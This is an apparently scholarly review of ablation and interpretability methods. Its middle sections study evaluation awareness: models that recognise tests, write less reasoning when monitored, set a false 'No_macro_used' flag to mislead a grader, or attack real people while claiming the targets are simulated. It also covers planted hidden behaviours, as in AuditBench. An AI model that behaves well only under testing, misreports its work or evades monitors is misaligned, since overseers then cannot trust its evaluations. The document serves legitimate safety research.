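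The control tasks also show how much the results vary by chance. Removing the stored route lowered success by 16 points in one control task where the system never stores a route, so with 50 episodes per task, a difference of that size can be noise. Zhang and colleagues also compared two versions of the system that should have behaved identically. Their outcomes differed in 11.9% of episodes, but their overall success rates differed by only 0.42 points.

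This casts doubt on one of the predicted effects. The 28-point loss in the table's last row averages a 48-point loss in one task and a loss of about 8 points in the other. The smaller loss could easily be chance. Each removal used only one random seed, so small differences are weak evidence.

The controls showed that a component can run without improving performance. In three counting tasks, the system recorded which object was where in 44–77% of episodes but never used these records, and removing them did no harm. In a separate test of 450 episodes, Zhang and colleagues removed tools that help the system keep track of an object's identity. Success fell by 49 points in tasks that later used this information and rose by 1.5 points in tasks where the tools ran but nothing used their output.

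Another of the ten changes removed the fixed rule that lets the system consult its memory only when the robot's next step depends on something in the past. Zhang and colleagues had a model decide each time instead, and overall success fell by 11.9 points. In a bin-filling task, lookups of remembered objects rose from zero to about 37 per episode. In a swing-counting task, irrelevant memories replaced correct positions from the current image and disrupted the count. The stored information was unchanged, but the rule had kept it out of decisions where it was irrelevant.

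## Does good behaviour depend on recognising a test?

Charles Ofria, one of the researchers behind the EQU study, once tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates, and the extra speed they gained by performing tasks interfered with the experiment. According to Lehman and colleagues, his system paused at every mutation and measured how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

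Replication rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment supplied the same inputs every time, while the normal environment supplied random ones. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test inputs. They passed the test because they appeared not to replicate, then replicated quickly in the normal environment. Deleting every mutant that replicated quickly in the test had left those that did so only in the normal environment, so the behaviour required no intention to deceive.

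Ofria removed the cue by drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. Organisms now performed the profitable tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of not performing it during the test, and so of surviving to benefit from it later. This strategy needed no cue, only a test short enough to pass by luck. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

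### Models that remark on the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's internal or stated recognition that it is probably being tested. If a language model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results will be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found low rates of deception, but could not rule out that these were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025).

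Evaluation awareness has since become common. Chinese models went from showing almost none to nearly matching American models within a few months, as Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that its newer models can often tell when somebody is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

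The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, described its recent findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of episodes in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). According to the same report, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

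The 96% figure measures how often the idea came up, not how much the model's behaviour depended on it. The easiest way to measure that dependence would be to compare episodes in which the model raised the possibility of a test with episodes in which it didn't. That won't work here because only 4% of the episodes are in the second group, and they may be unusual in other ways.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, concludes that many of the properties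 that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

### Suppressing the recognition

Researchers can instead treat recognition of a test as a part of the network, remove it, and measure the model's behaviour again. Two publications from 2025 introduced this approach. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often when it seemed to be under evaluation. They planted this dependency to try out the approach, much as Greydanus and colleagues had planted hints in Atari games. Suppressing the model's evaluation awareness made it write code as it would in ordinary use.

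The other was Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*. (A system card is a report that a developer publishes on a model's abilities and safety.) Anthropic did not plant anything, so it had no known answer to check its results against. Its procedure was roughly as follows:

1. Find directions in the model's internal activity that seem to represent the idea of a test.
2. Give the model scenarios that tempt it to misbehave, and count how often it does so and how often it remarks that the scenario is a test.
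3. Run the same scenarios while pushing the activity away from one of the directions at every position in the text.
4. Discard garbled responses and count again.
5. Repeat the experiment with unrelated directions.

One way to find a direction is to write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a test. For example, one of Anthropic's prompts stated that the assistant was undergoing testing in a simulated conversation with a user, and its partner stated that the assistant was having a conversation with a user. The calculation is then:

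v = average over the pairs of (activity on the test prompt − activity on the ordinary prompt)

new activity = old activity − s × v

Here s sets the strength of the push. If s is too small, the push has no effect, and if s is too large, the model produces nonsense. Anthropic adjusted s by trial and error to get the largest effects it could without seriously degrading the output.

This lesion is cruder than the one Hilton and colleagues performed, which removed exactly the activity along the buzzsaw direction. Suppose the activity along v is 3 during a test and 1 in ordinary use. Subtracting 4 during the test gives −1, which is below both values. The model may then behave in ways it never would in ordinary use.

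Anthropic tried suppressing 14 directions: four from pairs of prompts and ten from sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". It started with 100 "honeypots", invented scenarios in which the model could benefit from misconduct, such as deleting evidence before an audit. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often, and suppressing some of them also made it misbehave.

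| | Honeypots | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model mentions a test | over 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Intact model misbehaves | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Misbehaviour with a direction suppressed | 0% to 8–9% | up to a few percent | 0% |
| Older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaves | about 11% | over 40% | not reported |

The highest rate, 8–9%, comes from the most effective of 14 directions, and most of the others produced rates of 1–5% or zero. The sabotage test had 50 scenarios, so "a few percent" there means one or a few cases. These effects are small, but they matter because the intact model had a perfect record on all three tests.

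Anthropic also suppressed the directions in an earlier snapshot of the model, saved during training. The snapshot mentioned tests less often and occasionally misbehaved even without suppression. Suppression raised its misbehaviour much more, in some cases above Claude Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness probably accounts for some of the improvement during training, and that the model also improved in ways that do not depend on it.

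### What else could cause the rise?

The push might have damaged the model generally, making its good behaviour fail for reasons unrelated to testing. To check this, Anthropic suppressed ten random features with the same strength as the ten chosen ones. This reduced remarks about testing by less than suppressing the chosen features did, and it produced no misbehaviour. The result is good evidence against general damage for the ten chosen features, but weaker evidence for the four directions from prompt pairs, because Anthropic did not scale those to the same size.

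Individual responses give mixed evidence. In one honeypot, the intact model refused to delete incriminating files and never mentioned a test. With one of the testing directions suppressed, it completed its routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the suppression may have led the model to take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have degraded its reasoning somewhat. In another scenario, the steered model wrote that using certain customer data would violate company policy, and then used the data anyway. Damaged reasoning explains that response less well, because the model still identified the relevant rule.

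Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature might also make the model less suspicious in general. It might then miss signs that a user is malicious, whether or not anybody is testing it. In Anthropic's longer simulated conversations, the additional misbehaviour consisted of going along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios rather than pursuing harmful goals unprompted. This is equally consistent with a loss of suspicion and a loss of evaluation awareness.

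One could separate these explanations by giving the steered model an ordinary task that requires suspicion, such as sorting real invoices from fraudulent ones. If it misses more frauds, the direction does more than represent testing. One could also ask the steered model what is happening in the scenario and what each action would lead to. If it answers correctly and still misbehaves more, it probably understood the scenario.

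A direction could also combine evaluation awareness with good behaviour. If v were the average of a "this is a test" direction and a "behave ethically" direction, suppressing v would remove both. Anthropic considers this unlikely because its prompt pairs do not mention good or bad conduct, but it cannot rule it out.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) gives another reason to be cautious about what such a direction represents. It reports directions for six open models, built from 16 pairs of prompts using the recipe of Hua and colleagues. At each model's best layer, the direction correctly ranked a benchmark question against a real user's message more than 70% of the time. But benchmark questions and users' messages also differ in style and subject, so a direction could separate them without representing the idea of a test.

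Heidari and colleagues then found that the direction barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention being tested. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was below the figure for random directions. Yet when they steered activity towards the test side in four of the models, three mentioned testing more. On a scale from 0 to 3, the largest rise was about 0.7 points in one of the three and about 0.2 in another. Steering along a direction can therefore change a behaviour even if the direction explains little of the behaviour's natural variation.

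For this reason, Anthropic also studied the model without steering it. This corresponds to the third of Craver and colleagues' experiments, which checks whether a part's activity changes during normal behaviour. Anthropic used the earlier snapshot because the final model mentioned testing in too many of its responses to leave enough that didn't. It collected ten responses to each of the 100 honeypots and set aside those that mentioned a test. In the rest, the activity of the four features that had grown during training predicted misbehaviour only weakly, though better than chance. Evaluation awareness therefore seems to contribute to good behaviour in the normal model, but it explains only a small part of the difference between good and bad responses.

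Even if good behaviour does depend on recognising a test, the model may not be behaving strategically. Anthropic points out that recognising a test could remind the model of its ethical principles. The suppression experiment gives the same result whether the model is trying to impress its evaluators or has only been reminded of those principles.

### Newer models and better controls

By April 2026, Anthropic had improved the controls. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes suppressing three directions, each representing a contrast: being tested or not, being monitored or not, and behaving differently when observed or behaving consistently. For comparison, Anthropic built directions in the same way from sentences unrelated to safety, such as a pair about a train arriving at or leaving a station. These are a fairer comparison than random features because they come from the same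 procedure and represent a real difference in meaning.

Suppression moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly by making the model more willing to help users with harmful requests. Deception and cooperation with harmful operator instructions increased less, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Power-seeking and self-preservation hardly changed. One direction had the largest effects, while those of the other two and of the control directions were smaller or not significant. The steered model still misbehaved less than the intact Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic ran these experiments on an early version of the model, so the size of the effect may be different in the released version.

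Anthropic also tried to measure awareness that the model did not put into words, using an "activation verbalizer", a tool that turns a model's internal activity into a short plain-language description. After excluding scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring, it found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, and in most of these the model wrote nothing about it. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns from real programming work inside the company, it found only seven such signs. This low rate makes false alarms less of a worry, although programming work contains fewer dramatic situations than the tests do. The verbalizer's results also agreed only weakly with those from a direction built from prompt pairs, so at least one of the two is a poor measure of awareness.

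(The 7.6% and the 96% for Mythos 5.2 are not comparable. The first is a share of single turns, while the second is a share of whole episodes in a different set of tests.)

In one case from training, Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros but used them anyway, and set an unused variable called "No_macro_used" to true at the top of its script. The model wrote nothing about being graded, but the verbalizer's descriptions of its internal activity referred to a grader and to misleading it. Anthropic did not test whether this activity led the model to add the false label, and the descriptions may be inaccurate, so the example does not establish that awareness of a grader affected the model's behaviour.

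The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that the model remarked on testing much more often than earlier models did, but with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Anthropic reports a different measure for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed each test conversation, and a judge scored how clearly evaluation awareness had shaped a concrete choice. The share of conversations scoring at least 6 out of 10 was 43%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

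In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong contributor cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a good objection, because a judge who reads internal activity next to a decision may find a plausible connection, but only changing the activity can show whether the decision depended on it. Atrey and colleagues had already made the same complaint about saliency maps.

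### Changing the scene instead of the model

An experimenter can also add or remove the cue without changing the network, as Yang and colleagues did with the web-index label. Another LessWrong contributor, peralice, did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), using a programming honeypot in which models often take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when peralice added one sentence at the start stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The rate for the preceding version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

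Damage cannot explain the difference, because nothing inside the model changed, but a change in how the model interprets its instructions still could. A sentence about measuring behaviour may prompt the model to behave well without leading it to conclude that it is being tested. A sentence about a benchmark that measures speed would be a useful comparison. The author calls the result very tentative, and chose the sentence about behaviour because it had been the most revealing in earlier work. That sentence is also a far more obvious cue than most real tests contain.

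Removing cues is harder, because nobody has a complete list of them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI describes a tool it built to simulate realistic deployment. Small inconsistencies in a simulated file system or a tool's replies can still reveal a test. With Ofria's organisms, too, matching the test inputs to the normal ones solved only part of the problem.

Thinking that a situation is unreal can also accompany worse behaviour. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. If that belief caused the attacks, suppressing it should make the model behave better, the opposite of what Anthropic saw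 in the honeypots. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Its statements about simulation may therefore have been an excuse rather than the cause. The researchers recommend treating such misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that the situation is simulated.

Averaging results over many scenarios could hide effects of this kind. If suppression increases misbehaviour in half the scenarios and reduces it by the same amount in the other half, the average doesn't change. Researchers therefore need to report the results for each type of scenario, as Anthropic does.

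### What is a null result worth?

If a model still behaves well after researchers suppress its evaluation awareness, its good behaviour may not depend on recognising a test, but there are other possible explanations.

The attempt to suppress test recognition may have failed. Researchers usually check whether the model mentions testing less often, but a model can stop mentioning a test and still recognise it. The check also shows little if the model already rarely mentioned testing. Heidari and colleagues found that steering models away from the test side did not consistently reduce their remarks about testing, which is unsurprising because at least 93.9% of the unsteered responses contained none.

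The model may also have more than one sufficient reason to behave well. If either recognising a test or disapproving of fraud is enough to stop it from committing fraud, suppressing only the recognition won't lead it to commit fraud, as with the backup pair. This would be fairly reassuring, because the disapproval would still be there in real use. It would be less reassuring if the backup were another cue that exists only in tests, such as an instruction that no real operator would write.

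Small tests add another uncertainty. A model that misbehaves in 6% of situations has about a 5% chance of getting through 50 independent scenarios without misbehaving. For a model that handles millions of requests, a rate far below 6% would still matter.

The best support for a null result is evidence that the same procedure can detect a dependence when there is one. Hua and colleagues showed this for the general method, using a model they had trained to behave differently under evaluation. Anthropic showed it for the honeypots, where suppressing the same directions in an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 had a large effect. There is no such evidence for the financial-crimes test, because Anthropic presents the snapshot's results only for the honeypots and the sabotage test. It is more reassuring that the intact Sonnet 4.5 committed no crimes in any of the financial-crimes scenarios, including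 the 90% in which it did not mention a test, although it may have recognised some of those as tests without saying so.

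## When can dissection tell a legitimate mechanism from an artifact?

Suppose researchers suppress a model's recognition of tests and its good behaviour disappears. The experiment shows that the behaviour depends on recognising tests, but not whether that dependency is acceptable. Almost everyone would call it unacceptable, because they want the model to behave well in ordinary use, when nobody is testing it. Judging any dependency requires knowing what the system is for.

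### From dependence to legitimacy

The argument has three premises:

1. A lesion shows that performance depends on some part, input or condition, in the circumstances tested.
2. A dependency is legitimate only if the task allows it and it holds across the conditions of intended use.
3. The result of a lesion contains neither the rules of the task nor the conditions of intended use.

A lesion alone therefore cannot show whether a mechanism is legitimate. The first two premises follow from the definitions of a dependency and a legitimate mechanism, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the third premise.

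Judging the evolved radio to be an artifact depends on an assumption about its use. An engineer who learns that the supposed oscillator only amplifies radio waves from nearby PCs rejects it on the assumption that the circuit must produce its own signal, in places without those PCs. But suppose a company wanted a sticker that lights up when the computer underneath it is running. A circuit that responds to a PC's radio emissions would suit that product, and an oscillator that runs by itself would be useless. The engineer's assumption is so obvious in the laboratory that nobody states it, so the verdict seems to come from the discovery alone.

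We can't use the fitness function to decide which mechanisms the task allows, because an artifact scores well on it without serving the task's purpose, as the radio did.

Testing the system in many environments to see where it fails is often the most useful thing to do. But someone has to choose the environments, and that choice reflects a view about how the system is meant to be used. Switching off the PCs is a fair test of an oscillator, but cooling it to −150 °C is not, unless it will fly on a spacecraft.

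Researchers who plant flaws in models to test their methods also accept that those methods alone can't determine whether a mechanism is legitimate. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) define a spurious signal as an input feature that predicts the right output but isn't meaningfully connected to the process that generated the data. For example, a hospital's tag on an X-ray of a hand is not clinically relevant to the patient's age. They add that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately requires expertise in the subject. Liu and Chen similarly accept that if researchers claim only that they can control a model's output, an intervention that works through a hidden pathway may be good enough.

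### The radio as a sense organ

Bird and Layzell were interested in how new senses evolve, so for them the radio was a discovery rather than a fault. They argue that a device constructs a new sensor only when the device, rather than the experimenter, determines which disturbances in its surroundings become useful signals. The device must be physical, and its components must have no fixed functions and respond to many kinds of stimulus. The radio and Gordon Pask's iron threads both met these conditions. Pask trained the threads in about half a day, and grew other assemblies that detected magnetism or differences in acidity.

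Bird and Layzell accept that circuits of this kind do not always work elsewhere, and compare them to organisms that specialise in an unvarying habitat. An experimenter could constrain the search to make the circuits easier to understand, but would lose the possible benefits of unconventional designs, including new sensors.

The radio is good evidence that a search can give a circuit an input that nobody designed. It is harder to call the radio a sense organ, because it only amplified its signal and passed it to the output, and no other behaviour of the circuit depended on what the signal indicated. An ear is useful because an animal acts differently when it hears a predator. Pask's threads were closer to a sense organ, because they responded differently to different tones.

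### Four tests to add to a lesion

Answering four questions provides the information that a lesion does not. Two of the answers depend on the system's purpose, and the other two help check whether the explanation of its mechanism is correct.

**Is the system permitted to use the resource it depends on?** Someone who knows the system's purpose has to answer this, preferably before the analysis, because afterwards it is tempting to approve whatever the system turned out to use.

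To test whether a mechanism holds across the intended conditions, the experimenter varies whatever will vary in use, such as the temperature, the opponent or the wording of a question.

**Does a rebuild from the explanation work?** The experimenter builds a new system using only the ingredients named in the explanation. Layzell's NOT gate passed this test when a simulation worked with a plain resistor in place of the oscilloscope. Success shows that the explanation includes everything essential to the behaviour. It doesn't prove that the original works the same way, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as they did in the two controllers that found the middle of a room.

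**Does the explanation predict an unseen failure?** Someone can adjust an explanation until it fits every known result, but correctly predicting a new failure is harder. Hilton and colleagues did this when they edited an agent's buzzsaw detector.

The table applies these questions to five systems. The tool-using agent is the language model that learned to search the web when it saw an irrelevant label.

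| | Permitted? | Holds across intended conditions? | Rebuild works? | Predicts an unseen failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone discriminator | Yes, the search was free to use the chip's physics | Partly: worse outside its original temperature range and on another part of the chip | No, a simulation and a copy made from separate chips both failed | Not shown; the analysis predicts stable long-term running |
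| Evolved radio | Not as an oscillator, but yes as a new sensor | No test reported | No attempt reported | Predicts failure with the PCs off; no test reported |
| Triangle-seeking robot | Yes, it uses its camera | Reliable with two paper shapes; no others reported | No attempt reported | Predicts that it will approach the rectangle if one patch is held dark; no test reported |
| Sokoban planner | Yes, it computes from the board | Yes on standard levels, with little evidence beyond them | Partly: edited plans often change its moves, but nobody has rebuilt the whole network | Partly: strengthening the weights that extend paths let it solve one much larger level |
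| Tool-using agent | No, the label has no bearing on whether to search | No, it searches needlessly on labelled maths problems | Yes, in effect: training with the label produces the habit and training without it does not | Yes, needless searches on labelled maths problems, which were absent from training |

A mechanism can be well explained and still be an artifact. The tool-using agent's habit is an example, since researchers planted the label that caused it and so know exactly where it came from. Nobody has fully explained the tone discriminator, but an engineer who can control the temperature might reasonably accept its mechanism. Explaining a mechanism helps mainly by showing where to look for failures.

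The radio is the best-known artifact of the five, and its row in the table has the least evidence. Whether the robot's mechanism is legitimate depends on whether its task is to tell two particular pieces of paper apart or to recognise triangles.

The evidence for a legitimate mechanism is strongest for the Sokoban planner. Bush and colleagues also found that signs of planning emerged during training together with the ability to benefit from extra computing time. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if the plans helped the agent solve puzzles.

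An agent can also call a permitted tool without using the result. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) proposes three interventions to detect this in models that use tools to examine images. Researchers can switch the tools off, replace every result with a corrupted one, or replace a single result with a counterfactual one. For a single result, the calculation is:

contribution of the result = change in performance with the real result − change with the counterfactual result

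If the agent does just as well with corrupted results, its tool calls break no rule but probably contribute no information.

### Can an artifact contain knowledge?

Some dependencies are hard to judge because people cannot perceive what the system is using. The main case is adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a network give a wrong answer. The change to a picture can be too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes these errors to "non-robust features" rather than to bugs in the network. These features are patterns in the data that are highly predictive but brittle, and that people cannot understand.

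As evidence, they slightly altered pictures from many classes so that a trained classifier put them in the wrong class, and labeled each picture with that wrong class. A picture of a dog, for example, might be altered so that the classifier saw a cat, and then labeled "cat". They then trained a new classifier on the altered pictures. Most of the labels look wrong to a person, yet the new classifier did well on ordinary pictures with correct labels, so it must have learned from the faint alterations. According to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), this worked even when the visible content was systematically misleading, as it would be if every dog were labeled "cat".

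Whether such a pattern is an artifact depends on what the classifier is for. A classifier that relies on the pattern works on ordinary pictures of the same kind, which may be enough for sorting holiday photographs, but it is unsuitable for checking faces at a border because it fails when someone tampers with the picture.

Researchers dispute whether adversarial examples exploit real but non-robust features. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues credit commentators with replicating and extending their work, including by visualising useful non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial examples do not use such features at all. It calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) goes further and concludes that non-robust features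 are not real features. It argues that if they were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks that a pattern could support good predictions and still be an artifact. A lens flare, for example, comes from the camera rather than the scene, but it reliably indicates a bright light. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), Buckner calls for a theory of artifacts in deep learning to separate by-products of the network's own processing from real properties that only an "alien" perceiver can detect. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, he also notes that removing noise from pictures or rotating them defeated some early adversarial examples, but researchers soon found others that survived. Excessive sensitivity to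 fine detail therefore cannot fully explain adversarial examples.

The lens flare suggests that an artifact can be informative. A photographer who knows how flares form can use one to work out where the sun was, and also knows that a lens hood will prevent it. Without that understanding, the flare is only a correlation that may stop holding at any time. The same applies to a network's alien features. It makes sense to be cautious about them when we don't know when they will fail, but not to reject them just because people can't see them.

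### Finding a planted cue

All of these judgments assume that the dissection found the right mechanism. Researchers can check this only in a system whose mechanism they already know, such as the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied or a model with a planted flaw.

Adebayo and colleagues trained image classifiers with one of three planted cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a model relied on its cue, they added the cue to images that did not contain it:

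spurious score = share of images from other predicted classes that move to the cued class when the cue is added

Models above 0.85 counted as flawed. Models below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as sound.

Adebayo and colleagues then tested whether popular explanation methods could distinguish the two. Four of the methods produce maps of the pixels that supposedly matter. For images that contained the tag, they measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. A similarity of 0.5–0.7 is moderate, and one above 0.75 is high.

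| Method | Hand X-rays, flawed model | Hand X-rays, sound model | Dogs, flawed model | Dogs, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The columns for flawed models show that the methods can find a visible cue. The sound models ignored the tag, so highlighting it in their columns is a false alarm. With the dog photographs, the results for flawed and sound models are almost the same, and the gradient map highlighted the tag slightly more in the model that did not use it. Someone who saw only the map could not tell the models apart.

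All four methods did poorly with the blurred background, and also when the tag or stripes were absent from the images examined, as would happen if nobody suspected the cue. For three of the methods, the maps of flawed and sound models still differed considerably on tag-free images, with similarities of 0.32–0.42. But noticing this requires a sound model for comparison, and the difference would not reveal that the problem was a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues.

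A fifth method, TCAV, measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names. It detected the tag and stripes when the researchers tested for them, missed the blur, and did not falsely flag the sound models. Its weakness is that the user has to think of the right concept.

People did no better than these results suggest. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants who were not warned about possible cues gave flawed models a median rating of 3 whichever explanation they saw, so they did not clearly reject them. Among those who were warned, only participants who used TCAV clearly rejected the flawed models, with a median rating of 2.

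These are failures of explanation methods, not of lesions. Adding the cue and counting the changed answers, which gives the spurious score, is a simple and reliable intervention, but it is hard to know which cue to add.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, try to automate that step for text classifiers:

1. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short test that a computer can run.
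2. The program keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate sets of data.
3. A language model rewrites examples to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and a second model checks the rewrite.
4. If the classifier's confidence in the associated label falls, the pattern counts as one that the classifier uses.

They applied this to classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In the training data, the word "never" made the odds of a contradiction 2.86 times as high, but that association does not show that a classifier relies on the word. The rewrites confirmed nine of ten patterns for the model BERT but only six for RoBERTa, which did not rely on patterns associated with contradiction that BERT exploited. They also found again two biases known from earlier work, and found no exploited patterns in sentiment classifiers.

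Nobody planted these patterns, so we can't count how many the method missed. The method also doesn't settle what counts as legitimate, because it starts from a standard for what the task allows. Ravuru and Srivastava instructed the language model to propose patterns that are not logically necessary for the task.

### Finding a known circuit

Planted cues test whether a method finds the right input. Testing whether it finds the right internal parts requires a network with a known circuit. Transformers compiled from written instructions have known circuits, but most of their weights are zero, which makes them very unlike trained networks. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers to follow circuits chosen in advance.

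The training method repeatedly replaced one part's activity with that part's activity on another input. It required the output to change as the circuit prescribed if the part belonged to the circuit, and penalised any change if it did not. An earlier method had no such penalty, and in the networks it produced, the circuit's parts behaved correctly but other parts still affected the answer.

Even here, replacing parts with their averages had an effect only inside the circuit, while zeroing parts outside it also had an effect. Gupta and colleagues admit that the known circuits may therefore not be entirely correct. The parts outside the circuit may instead supply constants that the network needs, as unit U did in the robot.

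They used 16 of the networks to compare five automatic methods of finding circuits. ACDC, which intervenes on the connections, did significantly better than all the others except a gradient-based method called EAP-ig. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found no clear difference between ACDC and one of the methods it now beat. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) counts the errors of three methods, including its own, CircuitLasso:

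| Method | False connections per network | Missed connections per network |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 0.44 | 1.90 |
| EAP-ig | 0.54 | 1.65 |
| EAP | 0.85 | about 2.2 |

Between 72% and 81% of each method's errors were missed connections. The paper treats false connections as generally more serious, but a missed one may be worse when judging whether a mechanism is legitimate, because it could be the connection that carries a forbidden cue.

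*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, included one network with a known circuit. It measured how often each method ranked a true connection above a false one. Random rankings scored 0.44, and the best method, a variant of EAP-ig, scored 0.81. Exact patching scored only 0.28, even though it measures the effect of each connection directly instead of estimating it.

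This is surprising because exact patching had the best result for GPT-2 on completing sentences with the right name. Mueller and colleagues measured how far the faithfulness of circuits of various sizes was from perfect on this task. Exact patching scored 0.02, where 0 is perfect and random circuits score 0.75. They suggest that it failed on the known circuit both because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples and because it tests each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing several at once. One network is weak evidence against the method, but it shows that measuring every effect exactly does not guarantee finding the circuit.

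*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, among later entries to the same benchmark, combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. But a better faithfulness score may not mean a better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) collected 1,680 circuits that four methods had found across 14 tasks. When it compared circuits of equal size from the same method, the worse one sometimes scored higher on faithfulness.

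### Finding a mechanism that isn't there

A method can also wrongly suggest that a sound model relies on something it does not use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Parasite Features* how this can happen with interventions that swap a combination of signals between two runs.

A hypothetical language model correctly chooses "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones. It also has a neuron that registers whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. This neuron outputs −3 for "the man" and +3 for "the woman", while the signal for number is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. A researcher searches for a direction that makes gender control the verb and finds one that mixes the two signals equally.

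The gender and number signals are (−3, −1) in the run on "the man" and (3, −1) in the run on "the woman". Replacing only the first run's component along the mixed direction with the second run's adds 3 to each signal, half the gender difference of 6. The first run's signals become (0, 2), so the number signal is now plural and the model writes "are". The experiment seems to show that the model uses gender to choose the verb, although the gender neuron isn't connected to anything.

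Sutter and colleagues call such a result a parasite feature. They used a standard search method and found these features in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a proposed mechanism must predict the results of interventions, but that correct predictions are not enough to show that the model uses it.

For the related problem of hidden pathways, Liu and Chen's check detected 80–94% of misleading successes when the planted pathway drove single units out of their normal ranges, but at most 2.6% when every unit stayed within its range.

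### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

In the tests closest to a real safety investigation, researchers plant a behaviour instead of a cue or circuit. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained the models not to confess. An investigating agent, itself a language model, questioned each one and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

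| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and many automatically written texts for the model to complete | 58.0% |
| Conversation and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

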